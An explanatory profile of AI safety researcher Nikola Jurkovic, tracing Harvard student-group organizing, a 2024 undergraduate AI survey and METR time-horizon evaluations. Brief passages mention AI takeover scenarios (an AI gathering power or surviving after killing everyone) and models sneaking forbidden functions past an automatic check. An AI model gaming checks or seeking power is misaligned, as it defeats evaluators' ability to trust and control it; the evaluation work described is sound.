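# Nikola Jurkovic: from AI safety organizing at Harvard to research at METR

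## Who is Nikola Jurkovic, and how did Jurkovic come to AI safety?

Nikola Jurkovic (also spelled Jurković) is an AI safety researcher at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of advanced AI systems. METR lists Jurkovic as a member of technical staff who runs evaluations and works on threat modeling (working out how an AI system could cause serious harm) and AI forecasting. Jurkovic previously helped lead Harvard's AI safety student group.

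Jurkovic finished high school in 2020 and was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, by the fall of 2021. By then, or soon after, Jurkovic had also co-founded EA Croatia, a local group within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. Around December 2022 Jurkovic was a Harvard sophomore and an organizer of the Harvard AI Safety Team, now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). The group was founded in spring 2022, according to The Harvard Crimson. Jurkovic became its deputy director and now works at METR. By late 2026 Jurkovic was using LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk, to write about how to plan for artificial general intelligence within a year.

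Several terms recur in Jurkovic's work. AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. METR is most concerned about loss of control, in which AI systems more capable than people pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but Jurkovic defines it as a system that can do 95% of the remote labor (paid work done from a computer) that existed in 2022. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. One of METR's measures is an AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so an AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

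### School and the first career plan

Jurkovic's earliest relevant statement is a LessWrong comment from about June 2021. In a thread for offering or seeking apprenticeships, Jurkovic, posting as nikola, offered to mentor high school students in competitive physics, robotics with Arduino boards and 3D printing, mathematical animation in Python, self-study, lucid dreaming, and applying to American colleges from abroad. Jurkovic did not name a physics competition or result in the comment, and no public record of either has been found.

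In the second half of the comment, Jurkovic asked for a mentor who had mostly finished college. Jurkovic was unsure how much to care about grades, which courses to take and how far to follow the usual student path. The stated aim was "to maximize my positive impact on the long-term future", and Jurkovic did not mention AI.

Six months later, in *Helping newcomers be more objective with career choice*, Jurkovic and Daniel Wang (2021) argued that people who discover effective altruism often cling to plans they made before. Jurkovic's own example was an earlier plan to build space habitats, which would give people somewhere to live if Earth became uninhabitable. This was meant to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Jurkovic had settled on the plan in middle school after "maybe hours of non-careful consideration". After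 discovering effective altruism, Jurkovic took months to conclude that space colonization was far from a top priority.

Jurkovic was worried about extinction several years before choosing to work on AI. In the 2021 post, Jurkovic does not say what replaced space habitats, but mentions probably writing separately about the career change. No such post has appeared, and there is no known first-hand account of how Jurkovic first encountered AI safety.

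Several readers disliked the advice in the post. Stefan Schubert thought that "priming" newcomers to suspect their own plans sounded manipulative, and Jurkovic agreed and changed the title the same day. Another commenter, Khorton, pointed out that most people also want a career they enjoy and are good at, so a newcomer may have good reasons to keep an old plan.

There is better evidence about who drew Jurkovic further in. In *A model for engagement growth in universities*, an essay from late 2021, Jurkovic recounts that committed effective altruists from Stanford and Brown came to Cambridge at the start of the fall semester and spent a lot of time with a few promising people, including Jurkovic. The visitors gave introductory talks, held one-on-one conversations, helped with organizing and encouraged the students to think big. Jurkovic adds that some of those students had since become highly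 engaged, meaning that they gave most of their energy to the movement's causes. The essay's main claim, based partly on Jurkovic's own case, is that commitment spreads through contact with committed people. These visits promoted effective altruism in general, though, and Jurkovic does not say in the essay how much of the talk was about AI.

AI was at the center of Jurkovic's concerns by 2022. In an Effective Altruism Forum comment that year, Jurkovic compared AI risk with the ordinary risks of student life. College-aged Americans die most often by suicide or in vehicle accidents, and each kills about 1 in 6,000 of them a year. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2045, the chance averages roughly 2% a year. The chance for the coming year should be lower than that average, but Jurkovic found it hard to put it much below 1 in 6,000.

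The comparison also depends on the chance that AGI would kill everyone if it arrived. If the chance of AGI in the next year were 0.2%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone were 10%, the yearly risk of death would be 1 in 5,000, about the same as that of a fatal car accident. For someone who puts the second figure at 0.1%, the risk is 1 in 500,000 and the argument is much weaker. The comparison still shows that Jurkovic thought of AI as a danger to people alive now, on a scale that a student could relate to.

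### The Harvard degree

According to METR, Jurkovic holds a Harvard degree in "Artificial Intelligence and Society". The title would suit a special concentration, Harvard's term for a field of study that an undergraduate designs, but no public record confirms that the degree was one. The award date and required courses are also undocumented.

In a forum comment, Jurkovic wrote as "a sophomore planning to do alignment", which is the earliest clear statement of that intention. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Jurkovic was apparently replying to a prospective student who wanted to work on alignment and had asked for advice on choosing a college. Naomi Bashkansky, another Harvard sophomore who helped run the student group, answered that question in December 2022.

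Jurkovic thought Harvard had no up-to-date machine learning classes, so students who wanted to learn modern methods had to teach themselves, alone or with friends. Jurkovic considered the linear algebra and probability classes very good, and both subjects are useful for safety work. Formal prerequisites were easy to get around, and for two or three classes a few sentences about relevant experience had been enough. Students could also earn credit for studying alignment independently, which Jurkovic planned to do. Jurkovic strongly recommended "Evolving Morality: From Primordial Soup to Superintelligent Machines", a general-education course that dealt partly with AI safety.

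### The microdooms estimate

Jurkovic's most explicit case for working on AI safety is *Microdooms averted by working on AI Safety*, posted to both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum sometime between March 2023 and May 2024. Jurkovic was already an organizer at Harvard by then, so the post is better read as a defense of the choice than as its origin. In it, Jurkovic estimates how many microdooms (one-in-a-million probabilities of existential catastrophe) one more person averts by spending a career on AI safety. Jurkovic calls the models "extremely naive and simple" and assumes that existential risk from AI is above 20%.

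The main model has diminishing returns. It takes three inputs: a current workforce of 350 people, an ideal workforce of 100,000, and a fall in risk of 20 percentage points if the field grew from nothing to the ideal size. The benefit rises with the logarithm of the workforce, so each new person adds less than the one before. The post puts this in words, but a formula that fits the description is

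R(n) = 0.20 × ln(1 + n) / ln(1 + 100,000),

where R(n) is the reduction in risk that n people achieve. Going from 350 people to 351 raises R by about 0.000049, or 49 microdooms, which is the post's result. The answer depends heavily on how many people are already there. With 3,500 people in the field, the same formula gives the next one only about 5 microdooms.

The simplest model is a straight line. If growth from 350 to 10,000 people lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, each of the 9,650 newcomers would avert about 10 microdooms. A second model estimates the contribution of the existing researchers. If the 350 people together lower the risk by 10 percentage points, the average is 0.10 / 350, or 286 microdooms each. The contributions are very unequal, with a tenth of the people responsible for 90% of the impact, so the median researcher averts 31 microdooms and one at the 90th percentile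 averts 269, both below the average.

Jurkovic concluded from these figures that an additional career averts at least one microdoom. With 8 billion people alive, one microdoom corresponds to 8,000 present lives. GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of their impact, finds charities that save a life for roughly $5,000, so saving 8,000 lives at that rate would cost $40 million. Jurkovic then argued that AI safety probably saves present lives more cheaply than global health charities do, and proposed a new organization to evaluate AI safety groups and recommend them to donors.

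Commenters mainly objected to the method. One reader cited Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, who had argued in 2011 against taking expected-value estimates literally when their inputs are rough guesses. Karnofsky had found that the longer GiveWell examined an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found. A very high estimate should therefore be marked down sharply toward what is normal for charities, and the reader thought this applied even more to AI safety, where results come slowly and are hard to check. Other readers added that some safety work may do harm, and that a new hire may only displace someone who would have done the job anyway.

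The objection is strong because the inputs already contain most of the conclusion. All three models assume that risk falls by 10 or 20 percentage points, and the results shrink in proportion if that number shrinks. If the fall is 0.1 points instead of 10, the straight-line model yields a tenth of a microdoom per career, and the "at least one" no longer holds. The logarithmic curve also implies, oddly, that the first 350 people achieve about half of what 100,000 could. The post offers no evidence for the assumed fall. It is useful mainly for showing what someone has to believe for the career to be worth as much as Jurkovic thought.

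Jurkovic defended the microdoom as a unit more than he defended the numbers. He argued that people who disagree about the size of the future, say 10^20 people against 10^40, can still compare two projects by measuring both in microdooms. A reader named Pablo replied that this does not settle every disagreement. Microdooms measure total risk over all time, so two people who agree on how much a project lowers the risk in a given period can still differ a hundredfold in microdooms if one expects the dangerous period to last a hundred times longer.

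### AI ability in human working hours

In another early LessWrong comment, Jurkovic proposed an organization that would test whether AI systems can illicitly gather power, for instance by opening a bank account, and would warn the bank if they can. In a different comment, Jurkovic suggested that developers of a dangerous AI whose interests might matter morally could encrypt it instead of deleting it, using a method that nobody can break now but that people could break in 50 years. Jurkovic also argued that an AI could not kill everyone and survive unless it first had robots, or something equivalent, to keep its infrastructure running, since the power grid would soon fail. When a reader questioned the timing, Jurkovic conceded that an AI might last months rather than days or weeks.

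The comment closest to Jurkovic's later job, written no later than May 2024, is a proposal to measure how well people do on SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can fix real problems reported in open-source software. Jurkovic suggested giving software engineers about a tenth of the benchmark, around 200 problems, with roughly an hour and one attempt for each. At $100 an hour, this would cost about $20,000. A smaller sample would be cheaper but noisier. Jurkovic thought SWE-bench was probably the closest thing to a measure of how well language models do software engineering and AI research, and that a human baseline would help forecasters judge when AI would match human engineers.

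The proposed study resembles a time-horizon measurement, but it would give people a fixed hour and count how many problems they solve. A time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which an AI succeeds half the time. No public source links the proposal to Jurkovic's hiring at METR.

In another comment from the same period, Jurkovic was already using task length to measure AI's abilities. Someone had forecast a future in which AI could do only tasks that took people between one and ten hours in 2024, and had also put 90% on there having been no "singularity", meaning runaway technological change. Jurkovic found the two hard to reconcile. Jurkovic thought that once AI could do ten-hour tasks, employees at AI companies would probably work at least five times as fast, and put the chance of a singularity in the following months or years at at least 15%. Jurkovic also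 expected the companies' internal models to be ahead of the public ones, so by the time the public had AI that could do one-to-ten-hour tasks, the labs might have models that could do 10-to-100-hour tasks.

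## What did Jurkovic do in Harvard's AI safety student group?

Jurkovic was an organizer of the group in its first year and its deputy director by the summer of 2024. In the spring of 2024, Jurkovic also worked on a survey of how Harvard undergraduates use AI and what they expect from it. Jurkovic later wrote advice for people running similar groups elsewhere. Much of it covers how to run a reading group, which had been the Harvard group's main activity from the start.

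### How the group worked

Alexander Davies, a Harvard undergraduate, started the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) in spring 2022. Davies told The Harvard Crimson that the idea came from doing machine learning research and encountering arguments that more powerful AI systems could be seriously dangerous. Students had already spent a semester on outreach about existential risk, handing out copies of *The Precipice* (Toby Ord's book on the subject), running reading groups and holding weekly dinners. One of the founders wrote in *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, a 2022 forum post, that much of the group's early success came from that outreach, which had found people to invite. The founder also thanked Fiona Pollack, Trevor Levin and "Nikola", "without whom HAIST would not have happened". This is probably Jurkovic, who was an organizer by about the end of that year, though the post doesn't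 give a surname.

At first the group was about 15 students who met for two hours on Monday evenings, with dinner. They spent about half of each meeting reading in silence, usually research papers or forum posts on alignment, and much of the rest discussing what they had read. Nobody had to prepare, but to join, a student had to be considering a career in alignment. The founders emphasized research more than talk of extinction because they wanted students to find AI safety interesting as well as important. They acknowledged that some of the students they drew in might go on to do research that brought dangerous systems closer.

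The group grew quickly that fall, along with a sister group, MIT AI Alignment. In *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, from late 2022, the organizers report that more than 230 people applied to their introductory program and about 130 enrolled, in 13 weekly reading groups. About 60 were still attending when the organizers wrote. Nearly all the discussion leaders had done AI safety research, and most were PhD students. The two groups also held two retreats, where students met researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other organizations. Several students at each retreat said they had become much more likely to work on alignment or a related field. This fits Jurkovic's argument a year earlier that commitment to effective altruism spreads through contact with committed people, although what students say at the end of a retreat is weak evidence of what they will do later.

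The research program was less successful. It paired 20 students with mentors but didn't start until late October, so most did little research that term. One organizer guessed in the comments that the program was valuable mostly for what the students learned, and had told applicants that some of the projects were probably not useful for alignment. The organizers thought they had spent too much effort on beginners and too little on members who already knew the basics. They had also left the material many students liked most, recent work on the inner workings of neural networks, until the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had dropped out.

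By March 2023, according to The Harvard Crimson, the group had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and about 50 other students in its introductory fellowship. Members' research included new ways to detect anomalous behavior in AI systems. The group took the name AISST sometime between March 2023 and mid-2024.

The reading groups have kept much the same form since. The student team's page for its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* describes an eight-week program that runs every semester and summer. Small groups, each led by a member with research experience, meet over a meal for two hours a week. They cover how developers train language models, how training can produce unwanted behavior, and what researchers plan to do about it. More than a hundred people have typically applied each semester, and the team has accepted about half. A separate fellowship covers policy. AISST and MIT AI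 Alignment also run a weekend retreat every semester, where students have built transformers (the type of neural network behind modern language models) from scratch and tried to reproduce published results.

### Jurkovic's time as deputy director

*AISST’s 2024 Summer in Research* (2024), the group's review of its members' work, lists Gabe Wu as director and Jurkovic as deputy director, both in Harvard's class of 2025. Jurkovic must have become deputy director after March 2023, when Max Nadeau still held the post. His exact dates in the post and how he and Wu divided the work are undocumented.

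The group kept running that summer. *2024 Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowship and Socials in Boston* (2024) advertised two eight-week reading groups, one technical and one on policy, along with social events. Jurkovic also interned at METR that summer, so it is unclear how much of the day-to-day organizing Jurkovic did.

The AI Safety Student Team counted more than 24 papers and policy works that its members had released since June 1, 2024. The count shows that the group had become a place where active researchers met, but it does not measure what the group itself produced. The members included PhD students, postdocs and a researcher at Anthropic. Many of them worked with collaborators elsewhere, and a few of the papers were about MRI scans. Jurkovic's entries were the METR internship and the survey.

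### The 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates

The Harvard Undergraduate Association, the college's student government, commissioned the survey and worked on it with AISST and two other student groups. The results appeared in *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), by Hirabayashi, Jain, Jurkovic and Wu. The names are in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show who did what.

The survey was open from April 18 to April 24, 2024. The organizers advertised it to all undergraduates through an email from the association and the student houses' mailing lists, and gave $10 gift cards to 100 randomly chosen respondents. They received 326 anonymous responses. One item read, "While using generative AI, I have been abducted by an alien", and told respondents to choose the second option, "Disagree". The analysis excluded everyone who chose anything else, which left 273 people. The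 percentages below are based on those 273 people or on the AI users among them.

| Result | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI | 87.5% | everyone |
| Pay for an AI product | 30% | AI users |
| Go to office hours or ask course staff for help less often because of AI | about 25% | AI users |
| AI has influenced their choice of courses | 20% | everyone |
| Want more classes on how AI will affect the future | about 55% | everyone |
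| AI has changed how they think about their career | 55% | everyone |
| Worry that AI will harm their career plans | about 45% | everyone |
| Think AI will surpass people at nearly everything within 30 years | about 40% | everyone |
| Agree that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | about 40% | everyone |

Almost all the AI users used ChatGPT, and nearly half used AI at least every other day. Students heading for technology, finance, politics and most other fields were about equally likely to worry about their careers.

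The question about extinction used the exact words of a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which hundreds of AI scientists and public figures have signed. The statement calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority alongside" other dangers to whole societies, and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. According to the summary, 40% of students want the risk treated "with the same urgency" as pandemics and nuclear war. That is stronger than what the students agreed to, since "alongside" does not mean "equally". A student could also agree with the statement while thinking that extinction is very unlikely.

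Among students' answers to an open survey question about their biggest concerns about generative AI, Hirabayashi and colleagues counted 44 about job loss and 9 about extinction. Overreliance on AI, misinformation, misuse and inequality also came up more often than extinction, which suggests that extinction was not the first concern most students thought of.

The survey's main weakness is that respondents chose whether to take part. Harvard College has about 7,000 undergraduates, so fewer than one in 20 answered. The sample matched the college well by gender and class year but had too many computer science students and too few social scientists. The paper treats this as a minor problem, and a rough calculation supports that view. About half of the 98 respondents who had taken a class on AI expected it to surpass humans within 30 years. The overall figure was 40%, so about 34% of the other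 175 must have expected the same. If only 15% of all undergraduates had taken such a class, compared with 36% of the sample, the figure for the whole college would be about 37%.

That calculation corrects only for who had taken a class. Students with strong feelings about AI are more likely to open a survey about it, whatever they study, and there is no college-wide figure for how many students have such feelings to compare with the sample. The direction of the bias is also hard to tell, because enthusiasts and worriers may both be overrepresented. The 40% is evidence that concern about extinction was common at Harvard in 2024, but it is not a precise estimate.

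The paper recommended that Harvard give students free access to a paid chatbot, offer career advice that accounts for automation, and teach more courses on AI's future effects. It also proposed mental health support for students distressed by the prospect of advanced AI, and a general-education course on finding meaning in an increasingly automated world.

*Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a similar level of use in a later survey at another selective college, Middlebury in Vermont, where 82.5% of students used generative AI for academic work. The Harvard survey asked about use for any purpose, so the Middlebury figure does not show that use had fallen. Contractor and Reyes surveyed students between December 2024 and February 2025. About 27% of the college responded, a much larger share than at Harvard, and they weighted the answers to match the mix of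 majors. Among Middlebury students who used AI at all, about 45% did so at least a few times a week, close to Harvard's figure for use every other day.

The Middlebury data show change over time better because Contractor and Reyes also worked out when students had started using AI. Fewer than 10% had used it for academic work before spring 2023, and about 39% had by that fall. Most of the growth was therefore over within two years of ChatGPT's release, and Jurkovic and his coauthors surveyed Harvard near the end of it. Contractor and Reyes did not ask about extinction, so their survey cannot show whether students' views on that have changed.

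### Advice for other organizers

Jurkovic's advice has spread beyond Harvard. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports local and student effective altruism groups, keeps a collection of resources for AI safety organizers. In it, the Centre thanks Jurkovic for permission to adapt some articles but doesn't specify which ones.

In 2026 Jurkovic published *Common mistakes in AI safety group organizing*, which is mostly about university student groups. Several readers disagreed with it, and Jurkovic replied with fairly detailed reasons. The main dispute was over whether people should read during the meeting, as the Harvard group had done from the beginning, or beforehand.

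One reader thought people would not read at all unless they had to do it before a meeting. Jurkovic disagreed, based on experience with undergraduates, who often join a group without the intention or self-discipline to prepare. Jurkovic thought that reading in front of other people motivated them more, and that it let everyone know the others had done the reading, which homework cannot do. The reader also objected that reading during meetings wastes the time of people who have come prepared. Jurkovic agreed but thought this problem was rare, since most people who come to a reading group have not read the text yet. Jurkovic answered the complaint that a long text could take hours by saying that a student group should not assign much more than an hour of reading a week.

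The Harvard organizers had come to the same view in 2022. In the *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, they write that reading in the meeting led to much better comprehension and discussion, and that the longer meetings did not seem to tire people. They do not report a direct comparison with groups that read at home. Many people at MIT dropped out despite this format, and the organizers there suspected that some students disliked reading groups altogether.

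Online groups are harder, and Jurkovic was unsure what to do with them beyond encouraging people to keep their cameras on. AISST's 2025 announcement, *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*, has in-person participants read during a two-hour meeting, while online participants read for about an hour beforehand and then meet for an hour.

Jurkovic also advised organizers to group people by age and by how much they know about machine learning. One reader objected that anyone who understood a text could discuss it, and that introductory texts would not attract experts anyway. Jurkovic answered that a machine learning researcher gets much more out of a paper than an undergraduate does, even if both feel they understand it. Another reader agreed about grouping by knowledge but questioned grouping by age. Jurkovic replied that most graduate students would rather not be surrounded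 by undergraduates, based on talking to them and watching which events they went to.

The Harvard group's first members had mixed backgrounds, but in *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* the founder wrote that this was "not much of an issue", partly because explaining ideas to a committed newcomer is useful practice. But those members had all been considering a career in alignment. A program that takes in 130 people cannot count on that much commitment, so sorting by knowledge probably matters more as a group grows. The introductory fellowship now sometimes sorts its participants by experience.

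The founders of another university group described a different mistake in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. They began with a broad definition of AI safety that included bias, misinformation and deepfakes as well as extinction, and most of the people who joined cared mainly about present-day harms. When the organizers later turned to extreme risks, they could not tell how well members took the change. The Harvard group had largely avoided this problem by inviting people already interested in alignment.

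All of this advice comes from only a few years of experience. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a guide based on the views of organizers from 13 groups, estimates that there are about 70 university AI safety groups, up from almost none a few years earlier. It describes the opinions it collects as "rough early guesses".

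## What does Jurkovic do at METR?

Jurkovic tests AI systems at METR, studies how they could cause serious harm, and forecasts how quickly they will improve. The earliest known role there was an internship in summer 2024, when Jurkovic was still a Harvard student. Jurkovic is now a member of technical staff, but neither the date of that appointment nor the reason for choosing METR is documented.

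### Early work and current duties

Jurkovic and 22 co-authors wrote METR's November 2024 paper on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research problems that each take an expert about eight hours. One problem is to make a training script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. Another is to repair a language model with scrambled internal word representations. METR gives the same problems to people and to AI systems and compares their scores.

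A few months later, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon as a measure of AI ability. Jurkovic is one of the paper's 25 authors and, according to its contribution notes, "baselined SWAA and RE-Bench tasks and tested RE-Bench tasks". Baselining means doing a task while being timed, to provide a human result to compare with the AI's. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) is a set of 66 tasks that take a person seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password.

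Kwa and colleagues write that METR employees baselined the SWAA tasks, so Jurkovic seems to have been employed by METR before the paper appeared in March 2025, when Harvard's class of 2025 had not yet graduated. It is unclear whether this was the summer internship or a later job. The RE-Bench human scores came from outside contractors, so Jurkovic's own attempts probably served to check that the problems worked.

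Jurkovic's current duties include running evaluations. METR connects an AI model to software that lets it use a computer, gives it each task several times and scores the results. Someone also has to look for runs that should not count. For example, in one RE-Bench problem, models sometimes used forbidden functions in a roundabout way that the automatic check could not catch.

Threat modeling helps decide which abilities are worth testing. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) groups AI R&D automation with the abilities that could lead to loss of control. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, describes the worry that AI systems doing AI research could compress many years of progress into months. Forecasters try to estimate when AI will have such abilities, often by extending the trend in time horizons.

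### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on the tasks. For the 2025 paper, it used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people averaged about five years of relevant experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

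METR then has the AI attempt each task about eight times and records whether it succeeds. Finally, it fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the length of the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. The fit estimates β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

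Suppose an AI makes ten attempts at tasks of each of these lengths:

| Time a skilled person needs | AI's successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 |
| 30 minutes | 8 |
| 1 hour | 7 |
| 2 hours | 5 |
| 4 hours | 3 |
| 8 hours | 2 |
| 16 hours | 1 |

The fitted curve crosses 50% at two hours, which is the AI's time horizon. It crosses 80% at about half an hour, so people who need the AI to be fairly dependable can use it only for much shorter tasks. Neither figure is the time the AI spends working, which might be five minutes for a two-hour task.

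With this method, Kwa and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tested, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The SWAA tasks that Jurkovic helped time made it possible to measure the trend back to 2019, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every task that took a person more than a minute.

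### What the number leaves out

A time horizon depends on whose time METR measures. Kwa and colleagues took a few real problems from METR's own code and timed the people who maintained it and contractors who had never seen it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI systems' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes a capable newcomer two hours, which someone who knows the code well could finish in 7 to 24 minutes.

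Guesses about task length can also be far off. METR timed people on four problems labeled as taking under 15 minutes, and two took more than an hour. The problems came from SWE-bench, the benchmark on which Jurkovic had once proposed giving engineers an hour per problem. For 21 tasks in the 2025 task set, METR had only an estimated length because it had no successful human attempt to use.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and hardly any penalize a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear success criteria or a situation that changes while the AI works. The average score was 3.2, and none scored above 8. Each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. AI systems had improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which is some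 reassurance that the trend is real. But the comparison cannot show how fast AI is improving at writing a good research paper, which Kwa and colleagues thought would score between 9 and 15.

In March 2026, METR reported in *Notes*, its series of shorter research updates, that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written SWE-bench solutions that passed the automatic tests.

Fithian (2026) raises a statistical objection to the time-horizon scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed much of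 this easy range in 2023 and 2024, so part of the rapid growth in their horizons in those years may be an artifact of the scale.

### Jurkovic's tests of AI agents

Jurkovic has signed two updates in *Notes*, both from early 2026. The first, dated February 13, describes METR's measurements of time horizon with Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. Each agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools, runs its commands and manages what it can see of its earlier work.

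METR normally uses its own scaffolds, which could make a model look weaker than it is. In the 2025 study, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks getting good performance from each of two models, o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and little time on the rest. Kwa and colleagues called the results "a reasonable lower bound" for that reason. If a model had a much longer horizon in its developer's own product, METR's chart would understate what ordinary customers could already do. METR can check for this by measuring the commercial agents directly.

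In the second update, dated March 3, Jurkovic describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 to rebuild two card games, Slay the Spire and Balatro, as programs that run in a text-only window. Both games have many cards whose effects interact, so a copy can run without crashing and still get the rules wrong. Two runs are too few to estimate a success rate, and METR presents them as observations. They resemble ordinary software projects more than most of METR's tasks do, and a person watching them can notice faults that a pass-or-fail score would not show.

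### The November 2026 update

By then METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained that the model had nearly exhausted the task set, and that the human times for many of the longest tasks were guessed rather than measured.

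METR had already enlarged the set in January from 170 tasks to 228, including an increase from 14 to 31 in tasks that take eight hours or more. Adding more long tasks is expensive. A LessWrong post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the work of designing the tasks.

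On November 20, 2026, METR published results on new tasks, some much longer than the old ones and some more open-ended. Jurkovic is one of eleven contributors to the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The contributor list does not give his role. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

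Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier chart, compared with the seven months METR had found in 2025. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, they would have grown from one hour in early 2025 to about three hours by early 2026, when METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In January, Cotra's median guess was 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March Cotra considered that much too conservative.

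If horizons doubled every four months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, they would reach 167 hours, a working month, around May 2027. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that this would happen between late 2028 and early 2031, or as early as 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 continued. They warned that most of their uncertainty was about whether the trend would continue and whether it applied to real work, and both are still uncertain.

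AI systems did worse on tasks that needed judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz, one of the contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

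One likely reason for the difference is how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and gets rewards for success, works best when a computer can check the answer. A computer can't check a choice of research direction in this way, and it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Automating AI R&D requires choosing good research directions as well as writing good code.

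Outside analysts disagree about how far to trust the chart. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had put stronger people on the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time.

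Naam (2026) makes a more basic complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares METR-style horizons with data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best AI of September 2026, Naam's reconstruction gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data gives about 12 minutes.

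The comparison is less direct than it looks. Naam's METR-style figures are conversions from a different index of AI ability, not METR's own measurements. If OpenAI measured task length by the time its own staff would need, the difference between newcomers and insiders could explain much of the gap. And if a fifth of real requests are impossible for anyone, no AI can reach 80% on them, whatever their length. Even so, these problems probably don't fully explain a gap this wide, and the gap agrees with METR's own findings on messy tasks. The chart is better evidence of how fast AI is improving at well-defined work than of how long an employee could leave an AI to work alone on an ordinary assignment.

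### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

In the 2025 paper, METR expected substantial AI R&D automation once time horizons reached tens of hours. By March 2026 it estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and in August it went to Anthropic to look for signs of such automation. METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The citation lists only METR as the author, so it does not show whether Jurkovic contributed.

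According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

The main finding is that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable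 analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

Faster progress could have causes other than AI, such as more computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% figure is much less certain than the measured rise in scores.

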